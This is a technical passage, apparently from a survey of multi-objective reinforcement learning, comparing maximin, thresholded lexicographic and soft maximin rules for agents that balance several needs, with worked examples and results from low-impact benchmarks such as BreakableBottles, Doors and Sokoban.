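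Maximin rules are still sensitive to error when they score levels. An agent usually has only estimates of what an action will do to each need, and the worst of many estimates tends to be the most mistaken one. If all needs were equally well off and each estimate had a random error with standard deviation 1, the worst of three estimates would on average look 0.8 worse than the truth, and the worst of a hundred would look 2.5 worse. The agent would then choose between actions largely by which errors happened to be smaller. Leximin doesn't help, since noisy estimates almost never tie. Grouping related needs, or averaging several estimates of each one before taking the worst, reduces the error.

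The agent can also ask a person. This works best when it asks rarely, such as when every available action would push some need past its limit, or when the two best actions differ by less than the error in the estimates. A person can judge whether a cold night is worse than a dry one, which more temperature data would not settle. The needs become less satisfied while the agent waits for an answer, so it has to ask while it still has some margin.

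## Needs in order of priority: lexicographic thresholds

A designer can rank the needs in advance, for example food, then water, then warmth, whereas leximin gives no need a fixed priority. Under a strict lexicographic order, the agent compares two options on food, considers water only if they tie on food, and considers warmth only if they tie on both.

Continuous deviations almost never tie exactly, so a strict order leaves water and warmth with hardly any influence. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) deals with this by counting a higher-ranked objective only up to a set level. In its example, a hungry ass stands midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one, someone may steal the food on the other, so it guards both and starves. Under the paper's "watchmen's compromise", the ass eats at least the amount it needs to stay alive and, subject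 to that, loses as few plates as possible. Its food score is the amount it eats or the critical amount, whichever is smaller. All policies that keep the ass alive then tie on food, and the best of them is the one that loses the fewest plates.

A lower-ranked objective can also help an agent learn the higher one. Gábor and colleagues trained a tic-tac-toe agent whose first priority was to win or draw and whose second was to finish quickly. Against opponents that played at least partly at random, it avoided losing in 96 to 100% of the endings it could reach, compared with 74 to 76% for an agent with only the first objective. Untried moves seemed to lead to a quick finish, so the agent tried more of them. The single-objective agent did about as well once they made it explore more.

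### Thresholds, slacks and the choice of action

Tercan and Prabhu (2024) define the rule formally in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. Every objective except the last has a threshold $\tau_i$. To compare two options with values $u$ and $v$, the agent finds the highest-ranked of these objectives where $\min(u_i,\tau_i)$ and $\min(v_i,\tau_i)$ differ, and prefers the option with the higher one. If they never differ, the agent prefers the option with the higher value on the last objective. For a need, the value is minus the deviation and the threshold is minus the tolerance, so the need counts as fully met whenever the deviation is within the tolerance.

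To choose an action, the agent filters:

1. It starts with every available action.
2. For the highest-ranked need, it keeps the actions that it expects to leave that need within tolerance.
3. If no action does so, it keeps only those that come closest.
4. It repeats this for the next need, using only the actions that are left.
5. For the last need, it picks the best remaining action.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives almost the same procedure for agents that must follow norms, and calls the thresholded version more controversial than a plain ranking because the choice of threshold "may be somewhat arbitrary".

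A designer who doesn't know what is achievable can replace the threshold with a slack, which keeps every action within a set distance of the best one. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate a threshold with "I need to get there in 30 minutes" and a slack with "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". Slack adds up because the agent can use it at every decision. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a slack of $\tau$ per decision can lower the long-run value of the top objective by up to $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a slack of 0.1, the loss can reach 10.

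Here too, totals over a run can hide a short, severe shortage. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) avoids this by giving top priority to minimising the highest cost at any single moment of the run. The agent stores the highest cost so far in its state and minimises its final value, with a small slack that leaves room for the lower-priority objectives.

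### Which need goes without

Suppose the agent ranks food first, water second and warmth last, with a tolerance of 2 for deviations in food and water. The deviation in food is 0 under Neglect, 1 under Middle and 3 under Even, so the agent discards Even. Water is within tolerance under both remaining plans. The deviation in warmth is 4 under Middle and 5 under Neglect, so the agent chooses Middle.

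If warmth comes first with the same tolerance, no plan brings it within 2. The Even plan comes closest, at 3, so the agent chooses it without considering food or water, which are both out of range. The table shows the agent's choice for other tolerances. The tolerance applies to every need except the last in the order.

| Tolerance | Food, water, warmth | Warmth, food, water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neglect | Even |
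| 2 | Middle | Even |
| 3 | Even | Even |
| 4 | Even | Middle |
| 5 | Even | Neglect |

With a tolerance of 5, an agent that ranks warmth first chooses the coldest of the three plans. All three are within tolerance on warmth and food, so the agent chooses based on water. As tolerances narrow, the need that determines the choice shifts from the lowest-ranked to the highest-ranked.

While a higher-ranked need is out of range, the agent will accept any deviation in the lower ones to improve it. If the needs are ranked food, water, warmth and each has a tolerance of 2, it prefers deviations of (2, 9, 9) to (2.1, 0, 0). Improvement within the tolerance does not count, so the agent also prefers (2, 2, 3.9) to (0, 0, 4), letting food and water each deviate by two more units to bring warmth a tenth of a unit closer to its target. Food and water therefore tend to end up at the edge of their tolerance,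 like the temperature of a heated room with an unpenalised band. Random variation can then push them over, so the threshold has to be set some way inside the real limit.

### Why fixed weights cannot copy a strict order

Suppose a linear sum gives food a weight of $w$ and water a weight of 1. For the sum to match a strict order with food first, any improvement $\delta$ in food must outweigh any loss $b$ in water, so $w\delta>b$. However large $w$ is, this fails when $\delta$ is smaller than $b/w$.

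A weighted sum can reproduce a strict priority order if every deviation is a whole number from 0 to 9. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 turn each plan's deviations into a three-digit number, with Neglect at 005, Middle at 114 and Even at 333. The plan with the smallest number ranks first, as it would in the strict order. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), which is about planning routes for robots, points out that no function, linear or not, can reproduce a strict order on continuous values.

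If food has strict priority over water and deviations can be any real number in a range, no real-valued function can score every pair of deviations in the right order. Suppose one could. For each food deviation, there would be an interval between the score with water satisfied and the score with water one unit short. These intervals could not overlap, because a smaller food deviation always ranks higher, whatever the water deviation. Each interval would contain a rational number, so there would be at least as many rational numbers as food deviations. This is impossible because the rational numbers are countable and the food deviations are not.

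In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight reproduces a strict order, but to choose it the designer has to know the size of the smallest relevant difference. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *LPPG-RL* that practitioners set extreme weights by hand and search for ones that work, with no guarantee that the higher priorities hold.

Thresholds can select options that no linear weights would. Suppose three plans leave deviations in food and warmth of (0, 10), (4, 7) and (10, 0). With food first and a tolerance of 4, the agent chooses (4, 7). Under a linear sum with food weighted $w$ and warmth weighted 1, that plan beats (0, 10) only if $w$ is below 0.75, and beats (10, 0) only if $w$ is above 1.17. *gTLO* (2022) gives this limit of fixed weights as the reason for thresholded methods. An agent that can randomise does better on average by choosing (0, 10) 60%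 of the time and (10, 0) otherwise, which averages (4, 6), but one need is then 10 units off on every run.

### Why the usual learning method can fail

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the future reward of each action in each state and updates each estimate from the estimates for the next state. Thresholded Q-learning keeps a separate set of these estimates for each need and applies the filter to them. However, whether an action passes the filter can depend on information that the estimates leave out.

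One of these is what the agent has already received. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of food in a day and has eaten 8 by noon. It can now eat 5 units in a cold place or 2 units in a warm one. Its estimates count only future food, and 5 and 2 both fall short of 10, so it takes the larger meal and gets cold, although 2 units would have been enough. Peter Vamplew and colleagues had shown this kind of failure for objectives that give rewards before the end of an episode. The agent can avoid it, as with other non-linear rules, by storing past rewards in its state.

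Clipping estimates at the threshold causes a different error. Suppose the threshold is 10 and an action leads with equal probability to a place with 20 units of food or to one with none. The average is 10, which meets the threshold. An agent that clips its estimate at each place counts the 20 as 10, averages 10 and 0 to get 5, and rejects the action. Gábor and colleagues clip in this way, and acknowledge that their method gives only a lower bound on the true value and may miss the best policy.

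Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a small maze. The agent's first priority is to reach a goal, which gives a reward only on arrival, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. It can reach the goal in two moves by crossing a bad tile, or in four by going around. If the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, an action that enters the goal is worth 1, an action that leaves one more move is worth 0.9, and so on. With a threshold of 1, only the action that enters the goal meets it. Everywhere else the agent chooses the action whose value is closest to the threshold, so it takes the shortest route, across the bad tile.

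Lowering the threshold to 0.729, the value of the four-move route, creates the opposite problem. Bumping into a wall at the start now passes too, because the agent could still reach the goal in two more moves, which is worth 0.81. Bumping also avoids the bad tile, so it ties with starting the detour, and the agent may bump into the wall forever. Removing discounting doesn't solve this, because delay then never lowers the estimate. The agent would reach the goal if its second objective were to save time, but a need such as warmth gives it no reason to finish.

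### The BreakableBottles task

The thresholded agent can also stall when the top priority is to avoid harm. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, studied agents that should complete a task while disturbing their surroundings as little as possible. One of their test tasks, BreakableBottles, has five tiles in a row, with a supply of bottles at one end and a delivery point at the other. The agent can move left, move right or pick up a bottle, and it can carry two bottles at once. On each of the three tiles in between, an agent carrying two bottles has a 10% chance of dropping one. A dropped bottle breaks and stays on the floor. The episode ends when the agent has delivered two bottles.

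The agent receives reward through two channels. The task channel gives 25 for each bottle delivered and −1 for each step. The impact channel gives −1 for a bottle on the floor. Vamplew and colleagues compute it from changes in the state, so it penalizes each broken bottle once and not at every later step. The researchers judge the agent by a score it never sees, which equals the task channel minus 50 for every bottle on the floor at the end. This penalty represents a consequence that a designer forgot to put into the reward.

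Even this small task has 240 states, the product of five locations, three possible loads, two counts of delivered bottles and eight patterns of bottles on the floor. The Farama Foundation's public implementation, *Breakable-Bottles*, has 360 because it includes a third delivery count, for the final state with both bottles delivered.

The agent can carry both bottles together or make two trips. If it starts at the supply with empty hands, carrying both takes 2 pick-ups and 4 moves, for a task reward of 44. Two trips take 14 steps, for a reward of 36. An agent that carries both drops one with probability $1-0.9^3$, or 27%. It then has to fetch another, which brings the total to 15 steps and the reward to 35. The averages are as follows.

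| Method | Task channel | Broken bottles | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | **41.6** | 0.27 | 28.0 |
| One at a time | 36 | **0** | **36** |

An agent that adds the two channels with equal weights carries both bottles at once, since 41.6 minus 0.27 is more than 36. It would switch to two trips only if the weight on a broken bottle were above about 20. An agent that puts impact first, with a threshold of, say, 0.1 expected broken bottles, rejects carrying both at once. It makes two trips and gets the best hidden score without knowing the size of the hidden penalty.

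During learning, however, the agent tries random actions, and some of these leave it at the supply holding two bottles. It has no action for putting one back. Walking to the delivery point carries a 27% risk of breakage, which is over the threshold, while staying put carries none. The filter therefore removes the only action that would finish the task. The step penalty keeps growing, but it has no effect because it belongs to the lower-ranked channel. With a smooth sum, the penalty would eventually outweigh the risk. The thresholded agent stays at the supply with both bottles until another random action moves it.

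The agent escapes this state as training goes on, because it explores less and stops picking up the second bottle. After training, it performs as well as possible on the hidden score. But in some 5,000-episode runs, its task score stopped improving around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up with a smoother rule's score until around episode 4,000. This delay matters more for an agent that must learn while doing real work than for one that trains in a simulator.

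Vamplew and colleagues also found that thresholded choice works poorly when estimates are noisy. If an action's true risk is 0.09 and the threshold is 0.1, overestimating the risk by 0.02 rules the action out, whereas the same error would hardly change a weighted sum.

The stall depends partly on the design of the task. An action for putting a bottle back would remove it. The designer could also make delivery within, say, 30 steps the first priority and minimising breakage the second. The agent would still make two trips, since these take only 14 steps, but if it were holding two bottles it would have to set off before time ran out. It would therefore need to keep track of the steps already used.

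### What later algorithms guarantee

Skalse and colleagues' value-based algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each objective and filters actions with a small slack. They prove that it converges to the best policy under a strict order if there are finitely many states and actions and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The slack must also be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which a designer usually can't know beforehand. The algorithm eventually learns a safe policy but doesn't guarantee safe behaviour while learning.

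Their policy-based algorithms adjust the policy directly and add a penalty whenever pursuing a lower-priority objective starts to worsen a higher-priority one. They keep any convergence guarantee that the underlying single-objective method has. In a grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent on one step in ten, the value-based agent was the safest tested but earned no reward. In a simulated road junction, none of the methods had fewer collisions than a random driver, but they learned to reach the destination more often. When the first priority is too hard to improve, the agent can still work on the second.

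Tercan and Prabhu's method also adjusts the policy directly, and is designed for thresholds. The agent improves the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold, and changes the direction of each update to avoid harming the objectives ranked above it. The method tilts each update by a chosen angle towards improving those higher objectives, because a finite step in a direction that keeps them level to a first approximation would still lower any whose value curves downwards.

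Their method solved cases where thresholded Q-learning fails, but not reliably. It succeeded in 7 of 10 runs when the first objective was to avoid bad tiles, and in 4 of 10 when it was to reach the goal. In another test, the agent had to find a fruit with the right mix of six nutrients at the end of a branching path. Thresholded Q-learning and the method without the tilt both failed.

Qiu and colleagues compute a similar update with a method up to 20 times faster than general-purpose solvers. Each update follows the lowest-ranked objective it includes as closely as the higher ones allow, which can leave a higher objective stuck short of its best value. They therefore randomly choose how many of the top objectives to include in each update, so that each objective is sometimes the lowest-ranked one included. By default they allow updates that leave the higher objectives unchanged, so Tercan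 and Prabhu's objection applies. They prove convergence to a local or global optimum and give a lower bound on how each objective changes at every update. The bound subtracts a term divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$, which multiplies that term by 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$, so the bound can permit a substantial loss.

Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, bound the regret for every objective in the ranking. Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy over all of training. The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so with 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the average shortfall per episode is about a tenth as large. The proof assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, an assumption that few bodies or environments satisfy exactly.

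Language-model developers have begun to use priorities without such proofs. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) argue in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* that weighted sums are compensatory, so enough brevity can make up for a wrong answer. They train a model with several specialist teachers. They check each of the model's answers against a ranked list that starts with correctness and ends with conciseness, and the teacher for the first item the answer fails supplies the correction. They then remove any part of the correction that opposes a higher-ranked teacher.

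With four teachers, the model kept about 90% of the specialists' gains in accuracy and reasoning correctness, compared with about 57% for the next best method. With two teachers, it kept the full accuracy gain but only 46.9% of the gain in conciseness, so the lowest-ranked objective lost the most. Jang and colleagues describe the method as a local heuristic and don't claim that the final model is the best under the ranking.

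### Should vital needs come first?

With a fixed order, the designer doesn't have to set an exchange rate between needs. Changing units, such as recording food in calories instead of grams, has no effect as long as the designer converts the threshold too. Anyone can read the order and predict what the agent will give up. Tercan and Prabhu observe that if the agent can meet every threshold at once, the order doesn't affect the best policy. In a shortage, the order determines which need the agent leaves unmet.

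In a shortage, though, a fixed order among vital needs can be fatal. In the earlier example, food and water are 6 steps apart, both deficits grow by 1 at every step, and a mouthful takes one step and removes 6 units. The agent starts at the food with both deficits at 10, and dies if either reaches 30. If it ranks food first with a tolerance of 2, it eats twice, which brings its food deficit to 0, and sets off for the water. After three steps its food deficit is 3, so it turns back. It repeats this until it dies of thirst at step 20, never having gone more than three steps from the food.

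Planning ahead doesn't help if the agent judges each plan by the largest food deficit it reaches. Every trip to the water pushes that deficit out of the tolerated range, so even a perfect planner would stay at the food. The threshold has to allow for the whole trip, which adds 12 to the food deficit for walking and 1 for each mouthful of water. A workable threshold for a vital need is therefore much closer to the limit of survival than to the limit of comfort.

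Strict priority without a threshold also gives unlimited weight to tiny risks. If avoiding death comes first, an agent must refuse any drink that adds even a one-in-a-billion chance of dying compared with waiting a little longer. Skalse and colleagues' safest agent, which earned no reward, illustrates the problem. Treating all risks below some level as equal removes the problem, but the designer then has to choose the level.

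Soft trade-offs, such as a weighted sum of squares, handle these cases better, but they let an agent cross a fatal limit if its other needs improve enough. Strict priority is most justified when crossing a limit does harm that no gain in another need can repair. This is a reason to rank survival above comfort, but not food above water, because a well-fed animal still dies without water.

A designer can therefore use just two levels. The agent first keeps every need within its survival limit, with no order among the needs, and then trades off the remaining deviations. If the survival limit were 4.5 for each need in the three-plan example, the agent would reject Neglect and choose Middle over Even because Middle has the lower sum of squares (18 versus 27). If the limit were 3.5, only Even would pass.

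## Soft maximin: adding up concave transforms of each need

Under maximin and lexicographic rules, a tenth of a degree of warmth can outweigh any amount of hunger. Soft maximin makes this trade-off gradual by passing each need through a concave transform, a curve with diminishing returns, and adding the results. The curve is steepest where a need is worst off, so helping the worst need usually raises the total most, but a large enough gain in another need can outweigh this.

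### Rolf's exponential rule

In 2020 the roboticist Matthias Rolf proposed a rule with the name Multi-Objective Reward Exponentials, or MORE. Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right*, give it as

$$V^{\text{MORE}}=-\sum_k e^{-V_k}$$

where $V_k$ is the expected discounted return on objective $k$. The agent learns a separate estimate for each objective and applies the formula when it chooses an action. The total can never exceed zero, and it comes close to zero only if every objective does well, so a surplus in one objective cannot make up for a severe shortage in another.

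For a need with a set point, $V_k$ is minus the deviation $x_k$, so the agent minimises $\sum_k e^{x_k}$. Each further unit of deviation is 2.7 times as bad as the one before. The agent trades off need $j$ against need $k$ at a rate of $e^{x_j-x_k}$, which depends on the difference between the two deviations, whereas the rate under the Keramati–Gutkin drive depends on their ratio. Deviations of 3 and 1 therefore give the same rate as 13 and 11, about 7.4 to 1. With summed squares, the rates would be 3 to 1 and 1.2 to 1. The exponential has a slope of 1 at the set point, where the square has a slope of 0, so even a small deviation in a satisfied need counts against a plan.

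The rule avoids the two main problems with maximin. It ranks deviations of (3.1, 0, 0) as better than (3, 3, 3) because their total is lower, at 24.2 compared with 60.3. If the agent can reduce either its warmth deviation from 6 to 5.9 or its water deviation from 5 to 0, the first option lowers the total by 38 and the second by 147, so the agent drinks.

The rule weights each need in proportion to $e^{x_k}$. Byeon and colleagues' maximin algorithm, which spreads its weights across objectives to keep training stable, converges to weights of the same form. Its spreading parameter $\tau_w$ has the same effect as dividing every deviation by $\tau_w$ before applying the exponential.

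### Changing the units changes the plan

Multiplying every deviation by the same number can change which plan is best under the exponential rule, but not under summed squares. The table gives the total for each of the three plans, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Plan | Deviations × 0.1 | Deviations × 1 | Deviations × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect (0, 0, 5) | **3.65** | 150.4 | 22,028 |
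| Middle (1, 1, 4) | 3.70 | **60.0** | 2,996 |
| Even (3, 3, 3) | 4.05 | 60.3 | **1,210** |

When the multiplier $k$ is small, $e^{kx}$ is close to $1+kx$ and the rule behaves like a plain sum. When $k$ is large, the largest deviation dominates and the rule behaves like maximin. The choice switches from Neglect to Middle at $k=\tfrac14\ln 2$, about 0.17, and from Middle to Even at $k=\ln(1+\sqrt3)$, about 1.005. The original units ($k=1$) are just below the second threshold, so a 1% increase in the scale of the deviations changes the choice from Middle to Even.

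As with the drive function, there is a limit to how far the agent will neglect one need. With $N$ needs, it never chooses a plan whose worst deviation is $a$ over one whose worst deviation is $b$ if

$$a>b+\frac{\ln N}{k}$$

With three needs, the agent will accept a worst deviation up to 11 units larger than necessary at $k=0.1$, 1.1 units at $k=1$ and 0.55 units at $k=2$. The agent's choice in the warmth-and-water example also changes with $k$. At $k=2$, the tenth of a unit of warmth lowers the total by about 29,500 and the five units of water lower it by about 22,000, so the agent chooses warmth over water.

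A designer can control how strongly the worst need takes priority. Dividing each deviation by its tolerance, as in Bryson's rule, removes the arbitrary units, and multiplying the results by a chosen $k$ then sets the strength of the priority. At $k=1$, a need that is one tolerance further off than another counts 2.7 times as much per unit, and at $k=0.5$ it counts 1.6 times as much. Without this scaling, the choice of units implicitly sets $k$.

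In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) designed their curves for inputs between about −3 and 3, but acknowledge that their test tasks produced a much wider range. They suggest dividing each objective by its average distance from zero, without subtracting the mean. Leaving the mean in keeps a chronic shortage from becoming the baseline, but the division still shrinks the shortage. In the earlier example, where food had been off by 9 for months and water had averaged 1, the scaled deviations would be 1 for food and 2 for water, so the agent would still go for water, a problem that a fixed tolerance avoids.

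### Shifting the curve to set priorities

Adding a constant to one objective also changes the agent's choices. Al-Husaini and Rolf (2021), in *Priority-objective reinforcement learning*, use this deliberately. Their version, C-MORE, subtracts a constant $c_k$ from the return on each objective that should have priority:

$$V^{\text{C-MORE}}=-\sum_k e^{-(V_k-c_k)}=-\sum_k e^{c_k}\,e^{-V_k}$$

The second form shows that the constant is a weight. Setting $c_k=5$ multiplies the objective's weight by about 148. Unlike a strict priority, this advantage shrinks as the objective's return rises. Once that return is 5 higher than that of an unprioritised objective, an extra unit of return counts equally on both.

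In *Getting Priorities Right*, Al-Husaini and Rolf tested C-MORE on agents with one or two needs (energy and health) and a curiosity reward that was higher in rarely visited places. Each test had ten runs, in which the agents spent 100,000 steps in a grid of 7 by 7 or 7 by 20 squares, some of which restored a need and some of which damaged it. The priority constants were 5 for the needs and 0 for curiosity. In the large grid with two needs, an agent that added up the rewards had a clearly negative energy total on 96.8% of steps and a clearly negative health total on 57.5%, compared with 9.9% and 2.2% for C-MORE. The other three tests showed the same pattern, and C-MORE found the most rewarding squares about as reliably as the plain sum, or more reliably.

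The comparison puts the plain sum at a disadvantage because curiosity could add up to 7.9 per step, while moving reduced energy by only 0.1. Adding the rewards would therefore favour exploration unless the weights strongly countered it. The 2021 abstract criticises linear and ranking methods for depending heavily on the exact reward values the designer picks. C-MORE also depends on these values, since multiplying all the rewards by ten would make a constant of 5 a tenth as large relative to the rewards.

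### Four more curves

The exponential curve is almost flat above zero, so a MORE agent has little reason to pursue large gains. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023) compared it with four alternatives: exponential loss aversion (ELA), linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA), split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA) and squared error based alignment (SEBA). Each applies a curve to every objective and adds or averages the results. SEBA uses one curve for performance objectives, such as finishing a task, and another for alignment objectives, such as avoiding damage.

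| Rule | Transform of $x$ | Slope at −3 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 3 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | $-e^{-x}$ | 20.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| ELA | $1-e^{-x}$ | 20.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| LELA | $1+x-e^{-x}$ | 21.1 | 2 | 1.05 | none |
| SFELLA | $\ln(1+x)$ if $x>0$, otherwise $1-e^{-x}$ | 20.1 | 1 | 0.25 | none |
| SEBA, performance | $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| SEBA, alignment | $-x^2$, for $x\le 0$ | 6 | 0 | – | 0 |

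ELA is MORE plus 1, which makes it pass through zero. The constant doesn't affect any choice, and the two agents behaved identically when Smith and colleagues tested them. LELA falls steeply below zero and is nearly a straight line above it, so large gains keep almost their full value. SFELLA matches ELA below zero but flattens much more slowly above it. At 10, its slope is still 0.09, while ELA's is 0.00005. Under SFELLA, losses and gains near zero count about equally, but a loss of 1 counts 2.5 times as much as a gain of 1, and a loss of 3 counts almost 14 times as much as a gain of 3.

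If each need is scored as minus its deviation, the score is never positive, so MORE, ELA and SFELLA always make the same choices. They differ only for objectives that can go above zero, such as money, or food with no set point. LELA also chooses Middle among the three plans in their original units, but it does so only for multipliers between about 0.26 and 1.06, so its choice depends on units too. SEBA's alignment curve is the negative square, which chooses Middle in any units.

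### Bottles, boxes and doors

Smith and colleagues tested their rules on the BreakableBottles task and three related tasks that Vamplew and colleagues had used for their thresholded agent. In UnbreakableBottles, the agent can pick up bottles that it drops. In Sokoban, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can either push it quickly into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a longer route to push it aside. In Doors, the agent can reach the goal in 6 moves if it leaves the doors open, 8 if it closes them and 10 if it walks round. The hidden score also penalises open doors and a box left against a wall.

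Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then ran 100 more with learning switched off. This procedure was repeated 100 times. The table shows the average hidden score during training.

| Task | Thresholded | SFELLA | ELA | SEBA | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.81 | **6.54** | 4.08 | 1.43 | 1.48 |
| Doors | 3.87 | **4.38** | −9.33 | −0.48 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | **10.76** | −10.29 | 5.28 | −14.98 | −14.97 |
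| UnbreakableBottles | 27.09 | 27.99 | 16.35 | 28.71 | **28.76** |

After training, SFELLA and the thresholded agent both averaged 36 in BreakableBottles and 43 in Doors, so SFELLA's advantage there was that it learned faster. In Sokoban it never caught up, averaging 4.4 against the thresholded agent's 40. If every run ended with either the safe route (40) or the corner (−4), SFELLA took the safe route in about one run in five. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may do better in Sokoban if they get the impact right before pursuing anything else, as a threshold makes them do.

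SFELLA's formula explains its success with the bottles. Carrying both bottles at once breaks 0.27 bottles on average and scores $\ln 42.6+1-e^{0.27}=3.44$, while making two trips scores $\ln 37=3.61$. SFELLA therefore makes two trips, although it was not set to give breakage priority. Unlike the thresholded agent, it also cannot stall forever at the supply, because each wasted step lowers the expected task reward, and once this is below zero the exponential penalizes further delay more and more heavily.

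Smith and colleagues then repeated the experiment with one of the two rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. With the task reward rescaled, SFELLA did significantly better than the thresholded agent during training in 10 of 16 conditions and worse in 5. With the impact reward rescaled, they report that it did better in 5 of 16 conditions and worse in 2, although their table shows 6 in which it did significantly better.

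Rescaling affects the two rewards differently because SFELLA takes a logarithm of the task reward and an exponential of the impact reward. Multiplying a large positive task reward by 100 adds about $\ln 100$ to every option's score, so the comparison between options hardly changes. In BreakableBottles, SFELLA reached the best possible score after training at all four task scales. When impact was scaled to a tenth of its normal size, the penalty for carrying both bottles shrank from 0.31 to 0.03, too small to offset the gain in task reward, and the score after training fell from 36 to 16. At 100 times the normal impact scale, the trained agent was safe again, but it averaged −3.5 during training, compared with −0.5 for the thresholded agent and 6.1 for the plain sum. At that scale, any risk of breakage probably outweighed the reward for finishing.

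SEBA did no better than the plain sum in most tasks, partly because the tasks broke its assumption that alignment values never exceed zero. The agent receives impact rewards for changes, so closing an open door earns +1. SEBA squares this value and subtracts it, so it penalises repairing damage as much as causing it. SEBA also penalises small values too weakly. The square of 0.27 is 0.07, so SEBA penalises the risk of a broken bottle less than the plain sum does. When the impact reward was ten times larger, SEBA learned to make two trips.

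In a further experiment from the 2021 paper, Smith and colleagues rounded the SFELLA agent's estimates before applying the curve, to test whether smoothness helps learning. Rounding the impact estimates to the nearest 0.01, 1 and 100 gave average scores of 6.6, 4.1 and 1.4 respectively in BreakableBottles. Rounding the task estimates to the nearest 0.01 or 1 made little difference, but rounding them to the nearest 100 lowered the score to −40. Anything between −50 and 50 then counts as zero, so the agent can hardly tell whether it is making progress.

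In the other experiment, they applied the curves to each reward as it arrived rather than to the long-run estimates. SFELLA lost its advantage in BreakableBottles and did much worse than the thresholded agent in Doors. In the bottles task it kept up on the task reward but broke more bottles, which surprised them. The arithmetic helps explain this. Each step's penalty of 1 becomes 1.72, while a delivery worth 24 after that penalty becomes only 3.2. Two trips then score about −14 and carrying both bottles scores about −8, even with the risk of breakage, so the agent carries both. They expected both versions to reach the same values eventually, but this holds only when a single reward follows each choice.

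### Food, drink and gold

Rolf designed a task that comes closer to testing the rules on competing needs. An agent moves between a food tile, a drink tile and an empty tile. Each step on the food tile adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink. Each step on the drink tile adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food. Each step on the empty tile removes 0.001 of both. An agent can keep both rising by drinking for about five steps for every step it eats. This adds 0.01 of each for every six steps, before counting losses from walking between tiles.

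An agent that maximizes a plain sum gains 0.01 per step by eating and 0.002 by drinking, so its best plan is to stay at the food and let its drink level fall forever. In the experiment, the linear agent did settle on a single resource, while MORE and SFELLA both alternated. Over the last 5,000 of 20,000 steps, averaged over 100 runs, MORE and SFELLA spent about the same time at the food and drink tiles (529 and 538 steps). SFELLA collected slightly more food (0.98 against 0.55), equal to about four extra steps of eating.

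Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to how the curves treat temporary imbalance. MORE undervalues a surplus of food compared with the drink the agent uses up, so the agent tries to stay balanced at every moment and crosses the empty tile more often. With SFELLA, the agent accepts some imbalance and corrects it later.

They then added a gold tile, where each step adds 0.1 gold and takes away 0.018 food and 0.09 drink. Gold never runs down, so it works like savings rather than a need. They also tested higher values of gold. When gold was worth 1.6 per step, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold and MORE spent 40, for about 413 and 64 units of gold. Their text gives 413 as SFELLA's lead over MORE, but it matches SFELLA's total. MORE's visits peaked when gold was worth between 0.2 and 0.4 per step and then declined, because its curve is so flat above zero that a few visits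 already give nearly all the available value.

SFELLA lost about 2 units each of food and drink per 1,000 steps, which Smith and colleagues consider a small loss in exchange for the gold. For an agent with a body, the losses would keep accumulating. Drinking uses up food and eating uses up drink, so making up for one step on the gold tile takes about 5 steps of eating and 28 of drinking. An agent can therefore spend at most about one step in 34 on gold, or 146 in 5,000, without running down, even if it never has to walk. MORE stayed well below this limit and SFELLA exceeded it.

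SFELLA can do this indefinitely because the agent's record of old losses fades. Its state includes past rewards on each objective, but each step multiplies them by 0.99. A steady loss of 0.002 per step settles at a remembered deficit of about 0.2, however much food and drink the agent has actually lost, so the exponential penalty never becomes severe. A homeostatic agent should instead apply the curve to the actual level of each need, which does not fade.

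### Balanced on average, or safe?

The soft maximin agents in the 2023 paper average outcomes before applying the transform, so they are averse to imbalance between objectives but indifferent to chance, although the paper's title describes the method as risk-averse. Suppose an agent needs only food and water and has four options. The table shows the sum of $e^x$ over both needs for each option, first with the transform applied to the average deviation, then with the transform applied to each outcome before averaging. Lower is better.

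| Option | Deviations in food and water | Transform of the average | Average of the transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | (2, 2) | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Risky food | (0, 2) or (4, 2), equally likely | 14.8 | 35.2 |
| Coin toss | (0, 4) or (4, 0), equally likely | 14.8 | 55.6 |
| Lopsided | (0, 4) | 55.6 | 55.6 |

The first method ranks the lopsided option below the other three, which it ranks equally. The second method penalises both risky options. The gap between the methods always has the same sign, because a concave function of an average is never smaller than the average of the function (Jensen's inequality).

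SFELLA's agent avoids carrying two bottles because the impact objective counts an average of 0.27 broken bottles as a loss, not because the agent is risk-averse. It would object equally to a 2.7% chance of breaking ten bottles and to a hypothetical certain loss of 0.27 of a bottle. A risk-averse agent would consider the small chance of breaking ten the worst of these. Tracking past rewards lets an agent respond to bad luck after it happens, but does not make it give up anything to avoid bad luck beforehand.

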